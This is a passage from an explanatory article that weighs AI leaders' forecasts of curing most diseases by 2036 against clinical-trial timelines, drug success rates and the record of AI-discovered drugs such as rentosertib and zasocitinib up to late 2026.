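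Narasimhan estimated that scientists understand about 5% of what happens in the human body and a far larger share of how language and computer code work, which is why AI models learn those so much better. Rich Law, one of the people whose posts Marcus collected, wrote that data exist for less than 1% of biology. Nobody can list everything that happens in the body, so these figures are impressions, as is Amodei's guess that a few discoveries drive more than half of progress.

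The news site Transformer gave more concrete reasons in August. Researchers usually have to kill a cell to find out what is in it, so they can't watch the same tumour cells become resistant to a drug. A biopsy shows only some of the cells at one moment. Biologists have no equations for the body like those weather forecasters use to describe the atmosphere, and a computer cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded. Laboratories have decades of old records, many of them in paper notebooks or on floppy disks, but the chemist Derek Lowe, quoted in the article, doubts that anyone can clean them up enough to be useful.

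Amodei's reply is that AI will run the experiments and collect the missing data. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told Transformer that robots still do badly at laboratory biology because the work requires many small decisions based on faint signals. He thinks better AI and better hardware would help. Narasimhan doesn't deny that people will eventually fill the gaps. He says he differs from the AI industry over how long it will take (赵, 2026, *诺华CEO质疑AI业界的治癌预期 称对缩短新药研发周期过于乐观*).

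The record of Leiden's own company, Vertex, offers some evidence of how much that knowledge helps. In the Fortune article *Here’s how we got our drug-trial success rate over 70%*, Leiden (2026) writes that when Vertex's drugs failed in the past, its chemists had usually hit the target, but it was the wrong target. Vertex then limited itself to diseases where genetics or an existing drug had already confirmed the target. He says more than 70% of its drugs now succeed in trials, compared with 10 to 20% for the industry.

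Vertex's record supports Amodei in one way, because it suggests that better decisions can raise the success rate several times over without changing how trials work. But Vertex did this by turning down most diseases, along with promising discoveries and acquisitions that had no confirmed target. A company that hopes to end most disease can't be that selective.

### One word for many diseases

According to Transformer, "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, which affect different cells and parts of the body. Even one of these diseases can involve several organs. Breast tumours, for instance, release proteins into the blood that prepare other organs for cancer cells to grow there, before any have spread.

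This objection is much stronger against the word "relics" than against Amodei's plan. Amodei never expected a single cure for cancer, and he thinks AI could work on many problems at once, so 200 diseases would mean 200 projects. But even if each of 200 cancers had a 90% chance of a cure by 2036, about 20 would still have none.

Mental illness is difficult to cure because nobody knows how many diseases it includes. Psychiatrists diagnose depression and schizophrenia mostly from symptoms, whereas cancer researchers can examine a tumour's mutations. Two people with the same psychiatric diagnosis may therefore be ill for different reasons and need different treatments. Marcus called a cure for mental illness on this schedule "absolute fantasy". That may be too strong, since doctors have often treated conditions they could not explain, but a drug that works for a third of people with depression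 would not eliminate the condition.

Nicolas Kirchuk, who runs a company that develops cancer drugs, thought it realistic to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, as they do with HIV. Managing cancer this way, without curing it, would save a very large number of lives.

### What would have to be in trials already

IQVIA puts the median time from first human trial to approval at ten years. At that pace, a cure would have had to enter trials by November 2026, the month Amodei made his prediction, to be available to patients by his deadline of November 2036.

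Others give different lengths for human testing. *MIT Technology Review* put it at seven years, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), and Law put it at five to eight. An anonymous post that Marcus reprinted gave a median of 10 years and a mean of 14 for the 20 most recently approved drugs. Narasimhan expects the whole development process to shrink from 12 years to 8 within a decade. The stage before human trials now takes about four of the 12 years, and AI might save up to two of those four, so trials and approval would have to shrink by at least two years, to about six.

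| Time from first human trial to approval | Where the figure comes from | Latest start for approval by November 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 years | Mean in the anonymous post | November 2022 |
| 10 years | IQVIA's median for 2025 | November 2026 |
| 7 years | *MIT Technology Review* | November 2029 |
| 6 years | Narasimhan's forecast for the mid-2030s | November 2030 |
| 5 to 8 years | Law | November 2028 to November 2031 |
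| 1 year | Amodei | November 2035 |

*MIT Technology Review* concluded that curing humanity's ills within the decade was impossible. The seven-year median it cited doesn't quite show that, because a drug that entered trials in 2029 could still be ready in time. Half of successful drugs also take less than the median time.

But the AI that is supposed to find these cures has to be built first. If it arrived in early 2028, as Amodei's January estimate implied, and needed two years of laboratory work to produce a drug, the first human trial would begin in early 2030, a little under seven years before his deadline. At *MIT Technology Review*'s pace, that is roughly enough time for one attempt if nothing goes wrong. Nine out of ten drugs fail, and Amodei expects that researchers will need "a few tries". So for diseases that have no good drug in trials today, his deadline is plausible only if trials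 become much shorter.

### Ten times as many drugs

The time it takes to develop drugs limits how soon cures can arrive. A separate calculation shows how many cures would be possible if AI made the drug industry ten times as productive.

Ten times the 2025 total of 79 new drugs would be 790 a year, or 7,900 in a decade. About 95% of rare diseases have no treatment, which is about 6,650 diseases by the FDA's count of 7,000, or 9,500 by the NIH's count of 10,000.

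| | If there are 7,000 rare diseases | If there are 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases without an approved treatment | 6,650 | 9,500 |
| Share treated if each of 7,900 new drugs goes to a different one | All | 83% |
| Share treated at ten times the past rate of first treatments | 15% | 10% |

On the most generous assumption, a tenfold increase would be roughly enough. The last row is more realistic. In the past, just under ten rare diseases a year have gained a first treatment, and ten times that rate would add only 980 in a decade. To get near the upper figure, somebody would have to pay for drugs that only a few hundred people need, and AI that makes research cheap would reduce only part of that cost.

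If only one candidate in fifteen succeeds, 790 approvals a year would require almost 12,000 new candidates in human trials every year. If the whole industry matched the success rate Leiden reports for Vertex, it would need about 1,100. The tenfold decade also could not start in 2026, because most of the drugs that regulators will approve over the next several years are already in trials.

None of this matters much for the diseases that kill the most people, because they would need only a few dozen excellent drugs, which the industry could easily handle. By this calculation, the main obstacle to ending most diseases, counted by name, is the number of drugs needed, while time is the main obstacle to ending most of the disease burden.

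### Amodei's case for short trials

Amodei addressed trials in the 2024 essay, two years before most of these critics wrote. He agrees that trials are slow and that bureaucracy causes some of the delay, but he thinks much of it occurs because most new drugs barely work. When a drug extends life by a few months and has serious side effects, researchers need a huge study to detect the benefit, and regulators then struggle to decide whether it outweighs the harm.

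The statistics support him. Suppose half of all patients with some disease survive for a year, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a drug's effect with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. They need about 3,100 patients if the drug raises survival to 55%, but only about 40 if it raises survival to 90%. A few hospitals could find 40 patients in weeks or months, whereas the median trial in 2025 spent more than 16 months enrolling people.

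Regulators also move faster when a drug's benefit is obvious, and they have special tracks for such drugs. Amodei's main example is the mRNA vaccines against COVID-19, which took nine months. He thinks even that was too slow and that two months would arguably have been right. He concludes that a very effective drug could take about a year from start to finish. With many drugs in trials at once and a few attempts at each, he finds this "very compatible with radical transformation in 5-10 years".

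He also argues that the better disease models he hopes for could spare researchers some repeat trials in people, and that governments can change the rules. In his June 2026 essay, which Transformer quotes, he predicted many "interventions that work really well out of the blue" and asked regulators not to meet them with "excessive skepticism". In August, Zuckerberg called for streamlined testing and approval.

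Amodei repeated the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who had pointed out that most trials fail because the drug doesn't work. Ruxandra Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, replied that Amodei was confusing how likely a drug is to succeed with how long it takes to find out. Better drug design improves the odds, but doctors still have to recruit patients, ship the drug to hospitals and wait for results.

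Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster trials, uses osteoporosis as a test case. Rats whose ovaries have been removed lose bone much as women do after the menopause, and drugs that work in these rats usually work in people. As a result, 84% of phase 3 trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with 58% for all diseases. Yet those trials typically enrol 10,000 to 16,000 people, follow them for three to five years and cost between $500 million and $1 billion, because researchers have to wait for enough people to break a bone. Only two new osteoporosis drugs are in late-stage trials.

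This is good evidence that confidence in a drug does not make its trial short. But it doesn't fully answer Amodei, because his essay relied on the size of a drug's effect as well as the odds of success. A drug that prevented nearly every fracture would need far fewer volunteers than one slightly better than existing treatment. Teslo also accepts in a footnote that researchers can stop a trial early when the effect is overwhelming, but says this is not a general solution.

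### How long very effective drugs have taken

COVID-19 vaccines are the best example for Amodei's argument that clinical trials can be fast. Moderna injected its first volunteer in March 2020, and the FDA authorised the vaccine for emergency use nine months later. Full approval took until January 2022, but millions of people had received the vaccine by then.

The vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech was about as fast. Its phase 3 trial began in late July 2020 and eventually enrolled about 44,000 volunteers. By mid-November, 170 of them had caught COVID-19, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group. The difference was clear without much statistical analysis, but researchers got the result in under four months because the virus was spreading so quickly that nearly 1% of the placebo group fell ill within weeks.

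Other conditions were unusual too. Companies overlapped the phases of their trials, governments paid for factories before anyone knew if the vaccines worked, regulators reviewed data as it arrived, and volunteers were easy to find. Scientists had also spent years studying mRNA and related coronaviruses. Amodei could reasonably argue that governments might do much of this again for a promising cancer drug, but they could not make the disease progress faster. His two-month timeline would have left hardly any time for phase 3 as the companies ran it, since volunteers received two doses three or four weeks apart and then had to encounter the virus.

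Imatinib, a tablet for chronic myeloid leukaemia, is a better guide to how fast an outstanding drug can move in ordinary times. The first patient took it in June 1998. In the early trial, blood counts returned to normal in 53 of the 54 patients who received an adequate dose, mostly within a month. The FDA approved it in May 2001 after a review of about ten weeks, without waiting for phase 3 results. The time from first patient to approval was just under three years, less than a third of today's median and about three times Amodei's figure.

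Lenacapavir, the HIV injection that McCarty mentioned, is harder for Amodei to explain. The trial in which it gave complete protection began in August 2021, and the researchers ended the comparison early, in June 2024. Even with the largest possible effect, this took almost three years, because only about 2% of the women on older preventive tablets caught HIV each year and the researchers had to enrol and follow enough people to be sure of the difference. The FDA approved the drug for prevention in June 2025.

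Large effects speed up clinical trials, as Amodei says. Finishing trials in three years seems achievable for an excellent drug whose benefit appears quickly, though finishing in one year has happened only during a pandemic. A drug that needs three years could start trials as late as 2033 and still meet his deadline.

### Slow diseases and late side effects

The argument is weakest for Alzheimer's, one of the four diseases in Amodei's video. Suppose 1% of a group of older people develop it each year, and a new drug prevents every case from the first day. In a one-year trial with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 on a placebo, researchers would expect no cases in the drug group and about ten in the placebo group. That difference would be convincing, so on paper even an Alzheimer's prevention trial could take a year.

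The phrase "from the first day" is the problem, because changes in the brain begin perhaps 15 to 20 years before anyone notices symptoms. People who would fall ill within the next year already have most of the damage, and Amodei concedes that existing damage may be very difficult to reverse. Researchers would have to give a drug that stops the disease from starting to younger people, and they might wait more than a decade to see whether fewer of them become ill.

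Even a compromise can take years, as it did in the A4 study, a large prevention trial that began in 2014. Researchers gave a drug or a placebo to about 1,170 older people who had early signs of Alzheimer's in their brains but no symptoms, and tested their memory and thinking for four and a half years. In 2023 they reported that the drug had made no difference.

Drugs for ageing would take even longer to test. Teslo writes that researchers would have to follow large groups for decades to prove that a drug makes people live longer. Kimmel has the same problem with monkeys, since nobody can measure a monkey's lifespan any faster. Amodei largely agrees, which is why he wants a reliable biological measure of ageing.

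Such a measure would be a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that predicts the outcome doctors care about. Doctors already use blood pressure to predict strokes. With a blood test that reliably predicted Alzheimer's, a prevention trial might take one or two years. Amodei and Teslo both want more of these measurements, and AI could help find them. But researchers need long-term data from people to show that a measurement predicts the outcome. Teslo describes a 12-year effort to qualify bone density as an endpoint for osteoporosis trials. She blames its length on scattered data, poor funding and slow regulators more than on the science.

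A bad surrogate can also be misleading. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, because it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. The agency's advisers had found too little evidence that the drug helped patients think more clearly. The maker of aducanumab dropped it in 2024.

Safety also limits how small and short trials can be. The 40-patient trial that would be enough to prove a spectacular benefit gives the drug to only 20 people. If none of them suffers a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as one in seven. Under international guidelines, about 1,500 people should have taken a drug before approval, at least 100 of them for a full year, if it is meant for years of use against a condition that isn't life-threatening. A trial under that rule can't finish within a year, however well the drug works. Healthy people who take a pill to prevent Alzheimer's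 would want at least as much evidence of safety.

Dying patients reasonably accept more risk, and regulators let them. The FDA approved the first CAR-T therapy in 2017 and asked its makers to follow patients for 15 years. In 2023 the agency began investigating reports that a few patients had developed new cancers of T cells, the immune cells that the therapy modifies. Doctors still use CAR-T because the original cancer is far more dangerous. Faster approval for deadly diseases could work the same way, with much of the safety testing done after patients can get the drug.

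Because of these differences, shorter trials would help with some diseases more than others. Investors already prefer diseases whose trials give quick results. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that blood cancers, where the FDA usually accepts early measurements, attracted 112% more private research money than solid tumours, where it accepts them about half the time. Better AI could widen the gap, producing many new drugs for fast-moving cancers and few for the slow diseases of old age.

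### What each side grants the other

Amodei concedes more to the critics than his video suggests. In his essay, he accepts that even a cancer cure may have a minimum development time. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, he complained that getting from a good idea to a therapy can take decades. Anthropic acknowledged in October that most of its drug work, some of it on rare childhood diseases such as muscular dystrophy, had not reached human testing.

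The critics are optimistic too, though less so than the AI companies. Rod Wong, a doctor who joked that someone should send Amodei a chart of how drug development works, also called himself "an AI bull" and expects drug development to get a lot faster. Ricks hopes for specialised models trained on biological data. Pfizer's chief scientist, Chris Boshoff, told *MIT Technology Review* that AI was "creeping into everything we are doing every day", and that the company aims to double the number of promising drugs it can successfully test in late-stage trials.

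Narasimhan's forecast is the most specific. He hopes to cut development from 12 years to 8 and to raise the share of drugs that succeed after entering human trials from 8% to 12%. Novartis would then get 50% more drugs from the same number of candidates, each four years sooner. That would be a very large gain for a drug company, but a drug that Novartis started developing at the new pace in 2036 would not reach patients until 2044. He expects the outcome to fall somewhere between the hopes of AI companies and the scepticism of his own industry.

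Both sides also want to change the trial system. Amodei wants regulators to require less of drugs that clearly work. Teslo wants many more small, early trials, because AI can't learn to predict what drugs do in people without data from people. She recommends Australia's system, in which an ethics committee approves most early trials and the researchers only have to notify the regulator. Industry leaders told her that trials there start about twice as fast as in the United States.

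Narasimhan allows that trials could eventually become much shorter. If researchers could convince regulators that they can reliably predict how a drug will behave in people, he said, regulators might relax their requirements. Amodei is counting on much the same thing. Before regulators trust such predictions, researchers will have to be right about a good number of drugs, and the only way to check is to run the trials at something like today's speed.

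## What AI had delivered in medicine by December 2026

By mid-November 2026 the FDA had not approved any drug that AI had discovered or designed, according to the website AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. No other country appears to have approved one either. The most advanced were still in phase 3 trials or waiting for a regulator's decision.

That answer applies to drugs whose molecule an AI system largely proposed. A looser definition would also count existing drugs for which AI found a new use, and regulators have approved at least one. In February 2020, researchers at the London company BenevolentAI used its software to search for approved drugs that might help against COVID-19, and suggested the arthritis tablet baricitinib. The FDA authorised it for emergency use in hospital patients that November and fully approved it in 2022. In a British trial with more than 8,000 patients,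 12% of those who received baricitinib died within 28 days, compared with 14% of the others. This is probably the clearest case of AI helping to find a treatment that saves lives. The process was quick because doctors had already been prescribing the drug for years.

The consultancy IntuitionLabs points out that there is no official count of AI-designed drugs, because the FDA's records do not show whether a company used AI. It cites an analysis presented at a large cancer conference in 2026, which counted 117 "AI-enabled" drugs from 63 companies that had entered human trials. Sixty had completed phase 1 and only 8 of those had also completed phase 2, though completing a phase does not mean a drug passed it. An analysis from 2024, which IntuitionLabs also cites, found that 67 of the 6,147 drugs then in clinical development, or about 1%, were AI discoveries. Even 117 would be less than 2% of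 that total, so AI could hardly have changed the number of new medicines by now, however good it is.

The table shows three of the most advanced candidates.

| Drug | Condition | What the computer did | Stage in late 2026 | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Simulation and machine learning helped choose a molecule for a known target | FDA review | Decision in March 2027 |
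| GB-0895 | Severe asthma | AI improved an antibody against a known target | Two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people | Results in late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Rentosertib | Lung fibrosis | AI proposed both the target and the molecule | Phase 3 trial planned for 320 people | Results around October 2029 |

Among these three drugs, the more AI contributed, the further the drug is from approval. With so few drugs, that may be a coincidence, but it is also what one would expect, because companies used computers to improve molecules long before they trusted them to choose a target.

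AI has reached many more patients through diagnosis. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, radiologists who read mammograms with AI found 29% more breast cancers than those who didn't, with 44% fewer readings. Earlier detection can save lives with existing treatments, but the AI leaders' forecasts depend mainly on new ones. To produce new treatments as fast as the leaders predict, AI would have to speed up discovery, improve the candidates, or shorten human trials.

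### Rentosertib for lung fibrosis

The best clinical result so far for a drug that came from AI is in idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs for no known reason and typically kills patients within three to five years of diagnosis. Insilico Medicine's software combined biological data from scarred tissue with a score for how closely each possible drug target was linked to ageing, and ranked an enzyme called TNIK highly. TNIK takes part in several chemical pathways that drive scarring and inflammation, but one of the trial's lead investigators said nobody had linked it to fibrosis before.

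A second AI system then generated molecules to block the enzyme. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, the system looked for molecules that would form hydrogen bonds with one part of TNIK, and added a water-repelling piece to fill a deep pocket nearby. Insilico's scientists tested the result, rentosertib, in animals and then in 78 healthy volunteers. Their paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that it took roughly 18 months to go from finding the target to choosing the candidate.

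The phase 2a trial enrolled 71 patients at 22 sites in China, BiopharmaTrend (2025) reported. Researchers randomly assigned each patient to 12 weeks of 30 mg once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day, or a placebo. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was taking what, and patients could continue their usual medicines. The trial mainly tested safety, but researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, which falls as the lungs scar.

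Lung capacity rose by an average of 98.4 mL in the group on 60 mg and fell by 20.3 mL in the placebo group. The older drugs for this disease only slow the decline. Among patients who weren't taking those drugs, the gain was 187.8 mL (Buntz, 2025, *Insilico's AI-designed rentosertib shows promise in first phase 2a trial results*).

These averages come from very small groups, with only 18 patients on the high dose. In the published paper, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from 11 to 186 mL on the high dose and from −116 to 76 mL on placebo. A rough calculation from those figures puts the true difference between the groups anywhere from about zero to about 240 mL, so the drug may work very well or the apparent benefit may be due to chance.

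Only 12 of the 18 patients (67%) completed the treatment, compared with 88% of the placebo group. Across the trial, seven patients dropped out because of liver injury or dysfunction, and four of those were also taking nintedanib, one of the standard drugs. The researchers listed the small groups, the short follow-up and the fact that every patient lived in China as limitations. They called the results "encouraging for additional study", which seems about right.

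Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient had received a dose of rentosertib in phase 3. *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reports that 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres will take the drug or a placebo once a day for a year. Researchers will mainly measure how fast lung capacity declines, and will also record how long the disease takes to get worse. The design resembles that of the trial that won FDA approval for nerandomilast, a rival drug, in October 2025. The trial will test rentosertib without another fibrosis drug, and this may reduce the liver problems.

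The history of drug trials for this disease is a reason for caution. Another drug, pamrevlumab, clearly slowed the loss of lung capacity in a phase 2 trial that lasted almost a year and had 103 patients, but it failed in a phase 3 trial with 356 patients in 2023. Rentosertib enters phase 3 after a shorter and smaller phase 2 trial than pamrevlumab's.

If rentosertib succeeded, China would probably approve it first. In 2022 the FDA turned down a lung cancer drug whose main trial had taken place only in China, and the American phase 2a trial of rentosertib was designed for only 60 patients. Even if rentosertib were completely successful, it would not be a cure, and patients would have to keep taking it.

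Rentosertib is good evidence that AI can speed up discovery, since Insilico did in 18 months what traditionally takes drug makers four to six years. Buntz reported that by June 2025 the company had chosen 22 drug candidates and brought ten of them into human trials, so rentosertib is not a single lucky case. Amodei's forecast depends more on whether AI chose a better target than people would have, which should become clear in 2029.

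### Drugs that failed

An encouraging early result for a drug from Recursion, an American company, did not last. Recursion trains AI on microscope images of cells and looks for compounds that make diseased cells look healthy again. It used this method to pick out an existing compound, which it named REC-994, as a possible treatment for cerebral cavernous malformation, a condition in which clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain can cause bleeding and seizures.

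Recursion gave the drug or a placebo to 62 patients. In 2024 it reported that the drug was safe and that brain scans showed possible signs of smaller lesions in patients on the higher dose, though the patients did not feel better. Longer follow-up did not confirm those signs, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025. Its AI may have judged the cell images correctly, but a healthy-looking cell in a dish is only a model of a patient, and Scannell argues that searching faster doesn't find better drugs if the model is poor.

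After its success with baricitinib, BenevolentAI used AI to choose the target for a drug of its own, BEN-2293, an eczema treatment applied to the skin. In a 2023 trial, the drug was safe but did not reduce itching or inflammation more than a placebo. The same year, the British company Exscientia stopped developing its cancer drug EXS-21546. Verge Genomics used AI to find a treatment for ALS, a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, but the drug never got beyond an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026).

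These failures don't show that AI is worse than people at finding drugs, because about 14 in 15 candidates fail whoever finds them, and nearly every attempt to treat ALS has failed. But REC-994 and BEN-2293 both proved safe and weren't shown to work, which is how most conventional drugs fail too.

### Zasocitinib and the disputed label

If the FDA approves zasocitinib in March 2027, many headline writers will probably call it the first AI drug. Zasocitinib is a daily pill for psoriasis, a disease in which the immune system causes scaly patches on the skin. The American company Nimbus discovered it and sold it to the Japanese drug maker Takeda, which ran the large trials.

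Nimbus assessed more than 13,000 compounds using physical simulation and machine learning. The simulation calculates the forces between atoms to estimate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein. Chemists have used versions of this method for decades, and it needs no AI. Because the simulation takes a lot of computation, machine learning is used to choose which compounds to simulate, based on earlier results. Nimbus identified the compound in 2020, and Peter Tummino, its head of research, has declined to call it the "first AI-approved drug", AIAIAI.FYI reports.

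Nimbus did not use computers to choose the target either. It was looking for a better molecule against TYK2, an immune protein already backed by good evidence as a drug target. Bristol Myers Squibb has sold a pill against TYK2, Sotyktu, since 2022.

In two phase 3 trials of Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, 69% to 71% of patients on the drug had clear or almost clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 11% to 13% on placebo. More than 90% of the patients who responded kept the benefit through week 60, AJMC (2026) reported. In a direct comparison with Sotyktu, 35% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin after 16 weeks, compared with 14% on Sotyktu, and side effects were similar for the two drugs, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

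Zasocitinib is the strongest evidence in people that computation can produce a better drug candidate, based on trials with nearly 3,000 patients in total. People who define AI strictly will not count it. The label hardly matters for patients, but it does matter for the forecasts, because zasocitinib shows what good computational chemistry could do by 2020 and is little evidence of what the AI systems of 2026 can do.

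Generate Biomedicines developed GB-0895, the asthma drug in the table, by using AI to make an antibody bind more tightly and last longer in the body, so that patients need an injection only every six months. Another company already sells an antibody against the same target, but patients usually inject it every month. Fewer injections would be an improvement for people with severe asthma, but GB-0895 would not let doctors treat a disease they can't already treat.

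### Success rates by phase

Individual drugs can succeed or fail by luck, so a better test is whether AI-discovered molecules pass their trials more often than others. The most widely cited comparison is by Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group (BCG) in 2024, which Dubach calls the first systematic analysis. They found that 21 of the 24 AI-discovered molecules that had completed phase 1 succeeded, as did 4 of the 10 that had completed phase 2. The table compares these results with two sets of industry-wide figures.

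| Group | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered molecules (BCG) | 88% (21 of 24) | 40% (4 of 10) | No record yet |
| Industry, 2014 to 2023 (Norstella) | 47% | 28% | 55% |
| Industry, approximate (FDA public guide) | 70% | 33% | 25 to 30% |

AI's apparent advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. Compared with Norstella's figures, AI nearly doubles the success rate in phase 1 and clearly raises it in phase 2, but compared with the FDA's, the improvement is modest in both phases. BCG used a third benchmark, in which about 40% of ordinary drugs pass phase 2, and so concluded that AI made no difference in that phase.

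The samples are also tiny. With 21 successes out of 24, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 97%. With 4 out of 10 in phase 2, it could be anywhere from 12% to 74%. AI could have made drugs much less likely to succeed in phase 2, or it could have more than doubled their chances, so these data don't establish whether it helps.

IQVIA (2026) found that AI-enabled programmes at small drug companies had a phase 1 success rate of 75% over the latest three years, higher than at similar companies that did not use AI. Comparing similar companies is useful because phase 1 success partly reflects a business decision. A small firm with one drug and impatient investors has a strong incentive to continue after a mediocre result, whereas a large firm can switch to another drug.

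Success in phase 1 might not carry over to phase 2. A drug's safety, and how the body absorbs and gets rid of it, depend largely on the molecule. Chemists have measured these properties for many thousands of compounds, so AI has plenty of examples to learn from. Success in phase 2 depends more on the target, and no database lists the right targets for diseases that nobody has yet treated successfully.

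AI could change this if it chose targets better. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, BCG's summary of the analysis, Jayanth is hopeful because many companies are now working on the causes of disease as well as on molecules. Rentosertib is an early example of this work.

If AI raised Norstella's phase 1 success rate to 88% and changed nothing else, about 124 of every 1,000 candidates would reach patients instead of 67. This assumes that the additional drugs that pass phase 1 are as likely to succeed in later trials as the rest, but some may fail a phase later than they otherwise would have. BCG judged the net effect positive but modest, according to ProMarket. Even a doubling would be far less than the tenfold increase in Amodei's forecast.

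Drug companies seem to judge the odds similarly. In March 2026 Eli Lilly agreed to pay Insilico up to $2.75 billion for drug candidates, with only $115 million of that, about 4%, upfront. Lilly will pay most of the money only if the candidates succeed.

### What general-purpose models did in 2026

All these drugs began with specialised software, most of it several years old. Amodei and Altman base their predictions on general-purpose models, which had their first notable results in biology in 2026. None of these results had led to a drug candidate by December.

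*GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the most thoroughly tested example. OpenAI's researchers had general-purpose GPT-6 models use reasoning and computer code to design new proteins that would attach to chosen targets. Scientists normally use specialised biology models for this, and such models still helped supply sequences and choose which designs to test. In laboratory tests, proteins based on the designs showed evidence of attaching to five targets. About 11% of the designs worked, according to a UA.News summary of a report in *Nature*.

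A success rate of 11% is high enough to be useful, because a laboratory can test hundreds of designs at once and needs only a few that work. Google DeepMind's AlphaProteo, a specialised system from 2024, had already reached 88% on its easiest target, but the ability of a model trained mainly on text and code to produce working designs is new.

A protein that attaches to its target still has to pass the same laboratory tests as any other new molecule, then animal studies and human trials, before it can become a medicine. The patient's immune system may also attack it as foreign. The result is evidence of faster discovery, specifically in designing molecules, which was already the part of drug development where AI was strongest.

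In September, Anthropic's Claude found a possible mechanism for gene editing. If biologists confirm it, it would be the most direct support yet for Amodei's argument about the importance of new tools. They would first have to show that it works in human cells, cuts or changes the intended DNA and little else, and can reach the right tissue. CRISPR took 11 years to go from its gene-editing paper to its first approved medicine. At that pace, a tool discovered in 2026 would reach patients in 2037.

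In November, Claude also helped with the structure of the vault particle, a hollow, barrel-shaped object found in most human cells. Biologists discovered vaults in the 1980s and still do not know what they do. Some hope to use them to carry drugs into cells, but for now the work is basic science not aimed at any particular disease. It shows that AI can be useful in structural biology, which AlphaFold had already transformed.

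### Time in human trials

Evidence that AI has sped up testing in people is much harder to find. Rentosertib is the best case to check, because Insilico says it used AI at every stage, including to predict the results of its trials. The first volunteers took the drug around the end of 2021. The phase 3 results are due around October 2029. A lead investigator expects approval three to four years after the start of that trial if all goes well, which in practice means 2030. Approval would then come about eight and a half years after the first human dose, compared with an industry median of ten.

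That time includes a 15-month wait between the publication of the phase 2a results and the first dose in phase 3. The 18-month discovery stage probably saved two and a half to four and a half years. Without that saving, the drug would arrive between about 2033 and 2035, assuming the same trials.

Zasocitinib has moved faster. If the FDA approves it on schedule, it will have taken about seven years to go from identification to approval. This is mostly because psoriasis is common, so patients are easy to recruit, and visible, so doctors can see within 16 weeks whether a drug works. The FDA also agreed to a faster review. These advantages would have been the same if chemists had found the molecule without AI.

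Drug development times across the industry rose in 2025, returning to their longest point of the past decade, according to IQVIA. But most of the drugs that finished development that year had entered trials long before today's AI models existed, so the rise is weak evidence of what AI can do for trials that start now. Drugs that enter trials now will provide most of the evidence for judging the AI leaders' predictions in the mid-2030s.
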